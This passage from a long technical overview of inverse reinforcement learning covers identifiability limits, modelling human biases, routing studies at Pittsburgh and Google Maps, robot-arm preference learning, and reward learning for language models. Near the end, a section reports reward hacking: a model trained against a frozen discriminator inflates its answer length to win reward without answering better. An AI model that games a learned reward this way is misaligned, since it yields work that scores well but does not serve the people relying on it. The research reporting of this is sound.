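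- The courier wants nothing and follows the 6:3:1 split out of habit.
- The courier wants only to follow that split, and succeeds.
- The courier wants only to avoid following it, and fails completely.

For any pair that fits the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward generates that behaviour. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Each degenerate pair comes close to this minimum because it consists of a program for the behaviour and a few extra lines.

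Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the pair most people would consider reasonable is longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and no one has found a simple procedure for separating people's wants from their errors. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the argument is a conjecture.

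The argument depends mostly on the conjecture, because the proof shows only that the degenerate pairs are within some constant number of bits of the shortest pair. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a pair that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less probable. If people's behaviour really does come from wants and an imperfect planner, the shortest program for generating that behaviour might combine the two in the same way. The true pair would then be more probable than the degenerate ones. This is possible even though the true pair is complicated, because the behaviour is complicated too.

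Few people distrust simplicity in physics just because someone could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a law that lists every event. The comparison is imperfect, since a physicist mainly tries to predict events. An observer who can already predict everything the courier will do still has to decide which parts of the behaviour to call mistakes. The shortest program for a human brain may not contain separate parts for wants and planning.

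The result also depends on the programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, the single character "0" could stand for the true pair, making it the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the action with the highest reward, have short programs. This requirement is sensible, but it doesn't settle the choice between a reward and its opposite. Which of the two pairs is slightly simpler depends on whether the language has a built-in command for finding the largest number or the smallest, and that has nothing to do with the courier.

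Counting running time as well as program length doesn't help, because a planner that follows a habit runs as fast as a program that simply produces the behaviour. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex rules out the three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them. For example, a mixture could describe the courier as acting from habit in half of all situations and, in the other half, wanting to follow the split.

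Even if the conjecture is wrong, an observer in practice has to assume something about people that their behaviour doesn't show, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative assumptions" and point out that people must share many of them, since they often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want is enough to rule out the explanation that the courier hates the motorway.

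Evidence about how someone reaches a decision could also help. Suppose a poker player with a strong hand calls a confident opponent's bet. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. The two rewards are exact opposites, yet they lead to the same action through different calculations. To tell them apart, an observer would have to know what each step of her reasoning represents, which is hard to learn from a human brain.

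### Learning the errors from data

Shah and colleagues tested two assumptions that might make the problem solvable. One is that the observer already knows what the demonstrator wants in some tasks and can use those tasks to learn how the demonstrator plans. The other is that the demonstrator is close to optimal. In both cases, the demonstrator must plan the same way across similar tasks.

They simulated 12 demonstrators on random 14 × 14 grids. One was optimal, one short-sighted, one overconfident, one underconfident, one a naive hyperbolic discounter, and one a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter. The other six were noisy versions of these. A neural network learned the planner from 8,000 demonstrated policies, and for the first assumption, the rewards for 7,000 of them were known. The table shows the true reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

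| How the observer modelled the demonstrator | All 12 | Optimal | Soft-optimal | Naive, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 | 52.8 |
| Assumed soft-optimal | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 | 77.3 |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 | 98.5 |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 | 75.8 |
| Learned, with no starting assumption | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

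In the last row, the network learned the planner and the rewards jointly, with nothing to favour sensible planners. The inferred rewards were almost useless, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

Shah and colleagues considered their results mixed because a neural network is only an approximate planner. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner earned 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. They concluded that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their full results support that conclusion only for demonstrators without noise. For the five biased demonstrators without noise, the exact planner earned between 87.5% and 98.9%, more than any of the networks, even though it didn't model their biases. With noisy demonstrators, its score fell as low as 8.7%, and its average over all 12 demonstrators was 71.9%, well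 below that of either successful learning method. An exact planner that also allowed for noise might have beaten every method tested, but the comparison didn't include one.

### Informative mistakes

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied the best case, in which the observer knows exactly what kind of mistakes the demonstrator makes. They created biased demonstrators by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. For example, a smaller discount factor makes a demonstrator short-sighted, and inflating the probability of good outcomes makes one optimistic. They then measured how much probability a Bayesian observer gave to the true reward, out of 64 possibilities, in random ten-state MDPs.

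Every kind of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses could make the demonstrator more informative than a perfectly rational one. A rational demonstrator often does the same thing under many different rewards. In a simulated driving task, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars however much they valued speed. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, those who valued speed enough tried to overtake by leaving the road, while the others merged. The far-sighted driver's behaviour provided about 0.3% of the information needed to tell four possible rewards apart, and the short-sighted driver's provided 50%.

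Random mistakes can be informative for the same reason, so we can learn more from the courier's 6:3:1 split than from ten trips along a single route.

These benefits depend on the observer having the right model of the demonstrator. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat biased demonstrators as soft-optimal, it could score worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations. Their measure heavily penalises confident mistakes. An observer that becomes convinced of a wrong reward and gives the true one a probability of only 0.1% scores worse than one that ignores the demonstrations and gives each of the 64 rewards about 1.6%.

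The model of the demonstrator's bias doesn't always have to be exact. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one who assumed a soft-optimal demonstrator. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon, also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. But all of their demonstrators were simulated, and each had a single bias, while real people have a mixture.

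### How wrong can the model be?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, worked out when an observer can safely use a wrong behavioural model. Let f be the model the observer assumes and g the way the demonstrator really acts, both as functions from rewards to policies. The observer sees g(R*) for the true reward R* and finds a reward R with f(R) = g(R*). The model f tolerates the mismatch with g, up to an error of ε, if four conditions hold:

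1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), they are also at most ε apart, so the method would work if the model were right.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce too.
4. f and g differ for at least some rewards.

As in their work on transfer, the distance is 0 for rewards that rank all policies in the same order and 1 for rewards that rank them in opposite orders. Ordinary distance between lists of numbers wouldn't work, because doubling a large reward moves it a long way without changing any ranking, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

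By this standard, misjudging a soft-optimal demonstrator's noise level is harmless, because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward. If we assume that the courier tends to choose good routes when they really tend to choose bad ones, the distance is 1.

A wrong discount factor is more dangerous. Suppose someone with γ = 0.9 takes a reward of 6 now over a reward of 10 in five steps, which is worth 5.9 to them now. An observer who assumes γ = 0.99 will conclude that the later reward is less than 6.31 before discounting, mistaking impatience for a lack of interest. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that nearly all behavioural models, including the standard ones, are not robust to a wrong discount factor, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. The same is true of wrong transition probabilities, and so of demonstrators with false beliefs about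 what their actions will do. Even a small mismatch can cause serious errors, as with transfer to a new environment.

Chan and colleagues' finding that roughly correct models often work is consistent with the theorems. They averaged over 64 rewards that differed only in the values of three states, while the theorems cover the worst case over every possible reward function. Skalse and Abate's definition allows for a restricted set of rewards, so an observer with good reason to consider only a few candidates may be able to tolerate more error in the model.

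### Using imperfect demonstrators

Sometimes an observer knows roughly how good the demonstrations are, even without knowing what causes the mistakes. In ranked-demonstration methods, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, someone puts the demonstrations in order from worst to best, and the observer looks for a reward that gives the better ones higher totals. The usual model makes the probability that run i ranks above run j equal to

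exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

where Rᵢ is the total reward of run i. If three drivers hit five, three and one cars, and the ranking favours fewer collisions, the learned reward can favour hitting none, although nobody demonstrated that. The ranking supplies the outside information that Armstrong and Mindermann showed is necessary.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, point out that rankings can't help when the demonstrators are equally good overall but skilled at different things. Their method instead requires an upper limit, ε, on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. The observer keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator's shortfall is within the limit.

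For example, suppose the rewards of the three original routes are non-negative and add up to 1, and each courier is within 0.1 of the best. A courier who always takes the motorway fits a reward of 1 for the motorway and 0 for the other routes. A second courier, who always takes the park road, rules out that reward, because under it the second courier would fall short of the best by 1. Together, the couriers show that the motorway and the park road are within 0.1 of each other, and that the back streets can't be more than 0.1 better than either. A reward of one third for every route also fits both couriers. To avoid such uninformative answers, Kim and colleagues choose the remaining reward that gives the demonstrators the largest lead over a policy known to be bad.

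One test of the method used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that move the agent to another square. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal and ignored the others. The score measures how far the truly best policy falls short of the best possible return under the learned reward, so lower is better. Increasing the number of demonstrators from one to 20 reduced the method's score from 0.389 to 0.043, while the score for maximum-entropy IRL hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. At any given portal, 19 of the 20 demonstrators did the wrong thing, and a method that fits the combined data treats the majority's behavior as a preference.

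Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model on arithmetic problems that required calls to five software tools. Each demonstrator was competent at only one tool. With one demonstrator, the learned model ranked the correct response above one with at most one error 64% of the time. This rose to 75% with all five demonstrators. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32%, below the 50% that a constant reward would get.

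A reward that is the same everywhere would get a perfect score of zero on the grid, which is a weakness of the score. The method's rule for choosing among the remaining rewards therefore matters as much as the tests. The observer also has to get the limits right. If the right limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data.

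The demonstrators in these experiments made different mistakes, so each could provide information the others lacked. But people often make the same mistakes. If none of the couriers has heard of route D, and it is much better than the other routes, an observer who believes that each courier is within 0.1 of the best will rule out the true reward, and observing more of these couriers can't correct the error.

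## How well has it worked on real human behaviour?

Shah, Chan, Kim and their colleagues tested IRL on simulated demonstrators, whose mistakes they had chosen. Other researchers have used records of people flying, driving and guiding robot arms. Researchers can't directly observe what a pilot or driver wanted, so these studies usually judge a method by something observable, such as a stable flight or a correctly predicted route.

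### Helicopter aerobatics

In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues tried Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm on a real radio-controlled helicopter. They recorded a pilot's flight and used the algorithm to find weights for 24 features, including squared deviations from a target path, the size of the control inputs and how abruptly the inputs changed.

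The loop often produced weights that were unsafe to fly, probably because it can give almost no weight to a feature on which the pilot and the earlier policies already agree. Unlike a simulated car, a real helicopter can crash while the algorithm is still improving its weights. The researchers therefore followed the algorithm's general idea by hand, comparing each flight with the pilot's and adjusting the weights of the features that differed most. Their first controller for flips worked indefinitely in the simulator but oscillated in the air. The pilot's flips didn't oscillate, so the researchers raised the penalty for changing the inputs.

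The helicopter was the first to complete four manoeuvres on its own, including the tail-in funnel, a fast sideways circle with the tail pointing at the centre. Over twelve circuits, its root-mean-square position error was 1.5 metres. According to Abbeel and colleagues, expert pilots can keep that up for at most one or two circuits.

Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, inferred the path the pilot meant to fly instead of his reward. The pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers typically kept the best five runs. None was perfect, but the faults differed from run to run. The algorithm treats every run as a noisy recording of the same hidden path, stretched or squeezed in time. It estimates the path, uses that estimate to line up the runs, and repeats. A plain average of the runs would blend different moments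 of the manoeuvre and could produce a path that no helicopter can fly. The researchers also added advice an instructor might give, such as keeping the helicopter in one place during a flip.

After that, the reward only had to penalise departures from the path, and a fairly wide range of rewards worked. In one manoeuvre, the tic-toc, the helicopter rocks back and forth with its tail towards the ground, like an upside-down pendulum. The researchers had repeatedly failed to write a target path for it by hand, but the helicopter flew the inferred path at the first attempt. During rolls on the spot, its position varied by about 2.3 metres, compared with 4.6 metres for their earlier controller. They had also improved their model of the helicopter's dynamics, so the improvement can't be attributed to the inferred path alone. The pilot agreed that the computer flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

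These flights are strong evidence for apprenticeship learning but not for IRL. Abbeel and colleagues distinguish their method from IRL because theirs extracts a trajectory rather than a reward. A trajectory also gives little guidance for a different mission. For new missions, they suggested learning a library of short manoeuvres and having a planner put them in order.

### Pittsburgh taxi drivers

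Ziebart and colleagues developed maximum-entropy IRL to model how drivers choose routes. They collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They matched the records to a map and split them into about 13,000 trips wherever a taxi stopped for long enough. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too circular, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403.

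The map had over 300,000 road segments, which served as the states, and 900,000 possible moves between them. A route's 22 features were the miles on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. The method learned one set of weights for all drivers and destinations. Each model then predicted a trip's route from its start and end.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Routes at least 90% correct |
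|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Noise model used in Bayesian IRL | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

Learning from the drivers clearly helped, whichever method was used. Maximum entropy did best, but it beat the Bayesian noise model by only about one percentage point in shared distance, while both beat the fastest route by more than five. The fastest route was a fairly weak baseline, since it was estimated from each road's speed category and not from that day's traffic.

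*Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), compared IRL with models that predict a turn from what drivers did before at the same junction. With no information about the destination, such a model predicted 85.8% of turns correctly. Its accuracy fell to 59.3% when it also used the destination, with the map divided into four million possible destination cells, because few earlier trips matched both the junction and the destination. IRL predicted 91.0% of turns correctly, and 93.2% when its features included the time of day and traffic reports.

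The gap was wider for whole routes. IRL's predictions shared 82.6% of their distance with the real route, compared with 72.5% for the fastest route and 62.5% for the best copier. These figures are higher than in the other paper partly because the researchers trained on 80% of the trips and used more features. The copiers were tables of counts, so we can't tell from this comparison how a modern neural network trained to clone the drivers would do. The comparison does show that a compact reward helps when data are scarce, because a preference for wide roads learned in one district can be used in another where no taxi has been.

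The researchers wanted to build a navigation device that recommends the routes a good taxi driver would take. They found the quality of a recommendation hard to assess, so they tested predictions instead. A correct prediction may not be a good recommendation, because the driver may have taken a bad road out of habit or at a passenger's request.

It is also unclear whose preferences the weights describe. Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students to choose among routes between familiar places in six situations, such as the evening rush hour or just after snow. For the journey the students knew best, no route was the favourite of more than eight of them in any situation, and only six students kept the same choice across all six situations. One set of weights fitted to 25 drivers may therefore describe an average that matches no individual driver's preferences.

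### Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied the same idea worldwide. They trained on 110 million trips, using a road graph with about 200 million states. They believed this was the largest published study of IRL in a real setting, and they reported applying the result in Google Maps.

Routing suits a learned reward unusually well because each destination defines a slightly different task, but the rewards for the roads stay the same. With S road segments and A possible turns from each, a table of rewards needs about S × A entries, while a table of the right turns for every destination needs S² × A. For 200 million segments and three turns from each, that is 600 million entries against 120 million billion. A neural network could compress the second table, but Google would still have to run it at every step of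 every requested route. With a learned reward, Google can compute each road's reward once, store it, and use an ordinary graph search to find the best route for each request.

Training is harder because every change to the reward requires planning again. Maximum margin planning handles noisy human choices poorly, but it needs only the single best route, which Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, finds quickly. Maximum entropy handles noisy choices better but takes far more computation.

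Barnes and colleagues combined the two in a method called Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, or RHIP. It first gives each segment a value, the total reward of the best route from there to the destination. It then updates these values H times with the soft Bellman equation. The modelled driver chooses probabilistically for the next H segments and then follows the best route to the end. RHIP is essentially maximum margin planning when H = 0, the noise model from Bayesian IRL when H = 1, and maximum entropy when H is unlimited.

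The best setting was H = 10, which was slightly more accurate than maximum entropy and trained 70% faster. Barnes and colleagues suspect it is also closer to how people think. Someone driving from Leeds to London, for example, may compare several routes to the motorway but not every route across London.

Worldwide, the share of driving trips on which the top-scoring route exactly matched the one taken rose from 0.4283, for the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, to 0.4958. That is about one more trip in fifteen, a relative gain of 16%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the relative gain was about 24%, but only in the nine metropolitan areas that the researchers used for development. An exact match is a strict test, and the average overlap between predicted and real driving routes rose less, from 0.691 to 0.721.

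Results for driving in the same nine areas show where the improvement came from.

| How the roads were scored | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| RHIP, weighted sum of features | 45.5% |
| RHIP, neural network | 46.3% |
| RHIP, neural network plus a separate adjustment for each segment | 50.3% |

The separate adjustments account for just over half of the improvement over the hand-tuned penalties. With the same reward model, the probabilistic IRL methods performed almost equally well, with maximum entropy reaching 50.1% and the Bayesian noise model 49.9%. Maximum margin planning reached 46.8%.

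Some of these adjustments don't reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large positive reward for that segment. This reward is useful for giving directions, but it doesn't show that drivers like gated roads. An adjustment for one segment also can't be applied to a new road.

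The accuracy score measures agreement with the routes people took. It doesn't show that anyone arrived sooner, had a more pleasant journey or liked the advice. The trips also came from people with navigation switched on, so many were presumably following a route Google had already suggested. Their choices then reflect the old system as well as their own preferences. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that, even after they removed poor data, their method will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want.

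### Reading preferences from routes

The difference matters in practice to transport researchers. They use utility, the economists' term for how much someone values an option, to work out what a new road or toll would be worth to travellers. Suppose a model subtracts 0.1 from a journey's utility for each minute it takes and 0.5 for each pound it costs. A traveller described by those weights would pay 20p to save a minute, or £12 an hour, and a planner could use that figure to decide whether a bypass is worth building.

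A reward learned by IRL can look just like such a utility. In the Pittsburgh model, for instance, each extra road segment counted against a route as much as 1.4 seconds of extra travel time. That could mean that drivers dislike complicated routes, or equally that they lose a second or so at each junction, a delay that the travel times left out.

In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review research on how people choose routes and plan their daily activities. They warn that results from maximum-entropy IRL and from the economists' models are not interchangeable, even where the two use the same equations. A flexible reward can reflect GPS errors, congestion, how the sample was selected, and options that the traveller didn't have. The analyst usually doesn't know which routes a traveller considered, so cases like the courier who had never heard of route D are common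 in transport research.

In the review's terms, predicting unseen trips supports a claim about prediction for the same population and network. To call the reward weights preferences, a researcher needs assumptions that identify them or evidence that they stay stable across specified settings. Testing whether a method recovers preferences requires an actual intervention, such as a new toll, or data for which the true weights are known.

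Even an accurate model of drivers' preferences may not be enough to predict the effect of a closure. If a bridge shuts and every driver switches to the same back road, that road becomes slow, and some will switch again. Predicting this also takes a model of how travellers affect one another. The Google study used fixed estimates of travel times, so its learned reward can't capture these effects by itself.

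Tran and colleagues find the evidence strongest for planning on large networks, learning rewards that vary with context, working from incomplete records and generating realistic daily schedules. Evidence about real interventions and transfer between networks remains limited. The taxi and Google studies fit this pattern, since both tested their main predictions on later or withheld trips over the same roads. When Barnes and colleagues tried each region's model in other regions, it did worse. They attribute the drop to local preferences, though differences in map quality might also cause one.

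### Asking the demonstrator what matters

With 110 million trips, Google could learn something about every road. Someone teaching a robot at home might give only five demonstrations. A neural network can then easily base the reward on a detail that happened to be present, like the filling station on the courier's motorway. If the courier had said that the goal was speed, the observer would have known to ignore the filling station.

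Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use this kind of remark. Their robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. It describes the scene with 19 numbers, such as the position of the laptop and the angle of the gripper. The demonstrator also gives an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop", and a large language model marks which of the 19 numbers matter for it. Training minimises

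maximum-entropy loss + λ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) | r(s with number j disturbed) − r(s) |

added up over the states in the demonstrations. Here mⱼ is 1 if number j matters and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets the strength of the second term. Training therefore penalises the reward for changing when an irrelevant number changes. The researchers also tried deleting the irrelevant numbers altogether, but this did badly when the language model had made a mistake.

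People often leave out part of an instruction. If someone says only "Stay away", a language model fills in the missing part by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the arm swung wide around the table, the model takes the instruction to mean "Stay away from the table".

Hwang and colleagues simulated users with likes and dislikes about five things, including how close the mug came to the laptop and which way up it was. They scored each learned reward by how often it ranked the better of two movements higher. A method that used the instructions but no masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. When the instructions were vague, the language model's suggestions included the right completion 76.4% of the time, but the test covered only six preferences, each about a single object.

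In the test on a real robot arm, two experts guided the arm by hand to give 1,200 demonstrations, 24 for each of 50 preferences. The researchers then used each learned reward to pick the highest-scoring movement from a recorded set. The gap in quality between the chosen movements and the best available was 44.8% smaller than with the method that had no masks. With perfect masks instead of the language model's, the gap was 59.4% smaller, so the language model's mistakes noticeably reduced the improvement.

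The experts acted out preferences that the researchers had assigned to them, so the rewards could be scored against a known answer, which wasn't possible in the taxi and Google studies. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the method can discover a preference that a person hasn't put into words. *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* (Shipps, 2026) quotes Hwang saying that the method could help someone who "doesn't want to spell out all the details of a task". For example, a robot fetching a snack might have to avoid bumping into a laptop nobody mentioned.

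That use depends on the language model identifying the laptop as relevant. When instructions were clear, the model marked every relevant number as relevant, along with some that weren't. When they were vague, it caught 91% of the relevant numbers. Completing the vague instructions first lowered this to 88%, but the model also marked fewer irrelevant numbers. Marking too many numbers as relevant mostly wastes demonstrations, but missing one is more serious because training then discourages the reward from depending on something the person cares about.

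## What does it add to the training and study of language models?

Hwang and colleagues used a language model to help a robot learn a reward. Researchers have also applied IRL to language models themselves, both to train them and to infer what a finished model was rewarded for.

### Text generation as a decision process

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as an MDP without a reward, or MDP\R in Abbeel and Ng's notation. The state is the text so far, including the user's prompt, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probabilities for the next token. If the state is "The color of the sky" and the model chooses "is", the next state is "The color of the sky is".

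When a language model generates text, the environment is deterministic because each token is added to the end of the text. With a discount factor of γ = 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as one of 300, while a lower γ favours the shorter answer. The reward is the only part left to specify, since nobody has a formula for how helpful or polite an answer is.

After pretraining a language model on general text, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning on prompts paired with good answers. They adjust the model to maximise the sum of log π(token | text so far) over all the tokens in those answers. This is behaviour cloning with log loss, where each state is a prompt plus the answer so far, and the demonstrated action is the next token in the answer.

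In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial for engineers, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) expect IRL to generalise better than fine-tuning because fine-tuning suffers from compounding error. This argument is weaker for text than for driving, because knowing the dynamics adds so little for text. They also cite Foster and colleagues' finding that behavioural cloning with log loss need not get worse as sequences get longer, but note that nobody can minimise the loss exactly for a neural network.

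But Sun and van der Schaar point out that a developer can also use a reward to pick the best of several answers from the model. The reward makes it possible to train the model on its own answers, which may be better than any in the data.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

Most reward models for language models come from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers fit a reward r to these choices, using the same formula as ranked-demonstration methods. They then train the model to earn a high reward without moving too far from the fine-tuned version it started from.

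A demonstration has no second answer attached to it. To infer a reward from demonstrations, Zeng and colleagues assume that the demonstrator gives answer y with probability

π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref is a reference model, β sets how closely the demonstrator keeps to it, and Z is the sum of the same expression over every possible answer. A demonstration is therefore evidence for one answer over all the others, while a comparison is evidence about a single pair. The formulas for demonstrations and comparisons agree when there are only two possible answers, the reference model gives them equal probability and β = 1.

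The courier's ten trips are demonstrations. Asking the courier to choose between the park road and route D would give a comparison, even if the courier had never taken route D. Comparisons can also show how bad an answer is, while good demonstrators seldom write bad answers. Most people also find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one.

Comparisons from many people may not fit any reward function. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which three people each have a consistent ranking, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function can match all three majority preferences.

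Z sums over every possible answer and can't be computed in full, so practical IRL methods turn demonstrations into comparisons. They treat the demonstrator's answer as better than the model's own answer to the same prompt, fit a reward to these pairs, train the model on that reward and repeat. This works only if the demonstrator's answers are better. Zeng and colleagues tried it on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been fine-tuned on the same data. Its score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations marked out of 10, rose from 5.37 to 6.33 after one round and 6.60 after two. A related method called SPIN, which trains the model directly without a separate reward, reached 6.16 after one round but fell to 3.29 after the second.

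### PARED

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, propose a method much closer to Abbeel and Ng's. PARED, short for Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations, describes each answer with eight features. A larger language model scores the answer for helpfulness and harmlessness, a statistical program estimates how much of it belongs to each of five topics, and the last feature is its length. Training repeats four steps:

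1. The model answers a batch of prompts.
2. A discriminator learns to tell demonstrations from the model's answers, using the eight features, their squares and the product of each pair, which makes 44 numbers.
3. Each answer earns a reward of log D, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer is a demonstration.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

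Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matches only the average of each feature. The squares and products let PARED's discriminator also detect how much the features vary and which ones vary together. Suppose every demonstration is 500 tokens long, while the model writes 100 tokens half the time and 900 the other half. The average lengths match, but the average squared lengths are 250,000 and 410,000, so the discriminator can still tell them apart. Wiliński and colleagues show that the best discriminator of this kind does no better than chance exactly when the averages of all 44 numbers match, so PARED is feature matching with a longer list of features.

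In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered 2,000 prompts twice, once for adults and once for children, which gave 4,000 demonstrations. The learner, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, was a 3-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions. It wrote for both audiences, but each audience had its own discriminator. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's on 400 new prompts per audience. It judged every pair in both orders, and the win rates exclude pairs on which its two verdicts disagreed.

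| Training with 4,000 demonstrations | Adults | Children | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| PARED | 75.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| Average of helpfulness and harmlessness as reward | 75.4% | 69.3% | 72.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 75.9% | 87.9% | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then the average as reward | 68.6% | 79.0% | 73.8% |

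Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Here each pair contained a demonstration and one of the original model's answers.

On its own, PARED did worse than behaviour cloning. It also did no better than a reward that ignored the demonstrations and averaged the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. After fine-tuning, PARED raised the win rate by almost seven points, while the average lowered it by five. Learning how the demonstrations balance the features therefore helped only a model that had already learned to imitate them.

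With 500 demonstrations, fine-tuning alone won 57.9% of the time, PARED alone 64.6%, and PARED after fine-tuning 65.5%. A reward with so few weights should need less data than a clone, and this result is consistent with that. But PARED also had an advantage over fine-tuning, because its helpfulness and harmlessness scores came from a 27-billion-parameter model that had learned about those qualities from other data.

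The best method also depended on the model and the data. With Gemma 3 4B, another small model, PARED after fine-tuning won 61.8% of the time, but the simple average after fine-tuning won 75.9%. Wiliński and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on 4,000 demonstrations by DeepSeek-V3.2, using a different set of prompts. There PARED alone won 71.7% of the time, compared with 66.6% for PARED after fine-tuning and 56.1% for fine-tuning alone.

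All of these win rates come from a single language model acting as judge. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that this judge may favour certain styles or lengths, and their error margins don't cover differences between training runs. Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from other language models, so the experiments don't show how well PARED would learn from people.

PARED depends heavily on its hand-picked features. If the demonstrations always mention their sources but this affects none of the eight features, PARED won't train the model to do the same. Including a feature can also hurt. PARED alone won 84.6% of the time without the length feature and 72.1% with it. The comparison is rough because Gemini judged the two versions in separate batches, but leaving out length seems to have helped about as much as fine-tuning first.

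A discriminator that is good at recognising demonstrations may also be poor at judging quality. In another test, PARED's discriminators scored a demonstration above an answer by GPT-OSS-20B in 87.5% of pairs. Yet when Wiliński and colleagues used those scores to pick the best of 16 answers by GPT-OSS-20B, the chosen answer beat a random one only 58.2% of the time. The 16 answers were often similar, which left little to choose between. But when GPT-5.1 wrote both the demonstrations and the ordinary answers, a discriminator ranked only 67.6% of pairs correctly, so some of the earlier success evidently came from recognising which model had written the answer.

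### The length shortcut

Wiliński and colleagues also tried fitting the discriminator once, before reinforcement learning, and leaving it unchanged. This fixed discriminator gave length a positive weight, and the fine-tuned model learned to get more reward by writing longer answers. Its average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged only 532. By the end, the discriminator scored the model's answer above a demonstration in about 92% of pairs, but the model's win rate was only 58.1%. When the researchers kept refitting the discriminator during training, answers averaged 648 tokens at the end and the win rate was 85.8%.

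Abbeel and Ng's loop corrects itself in the same way, because it chooses new weights after every policy. Freezing the discriminator is like stopping after one round and treating those weights as the true reward. The final reward from PARED has the same limitation, because it separates the demonstrations from the answers the model was writing at that point in training. A different model trained with this reward could learn a new shortcut.

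Closer feature matching doesn't explain PARED's best result either. Wiliński and colleagues measured the distance between the model's answers and the demonstrations across all eight features. Starting from the original model, PARED reduced this distance from 0.0650 to 0.0199. Starting from the fine-tuned model, it increased the distance from 0.0075 to 0.0236, even though the win rate rose. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee depends on a close match, so it can't account for the higher win rate.

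### A reward for every token

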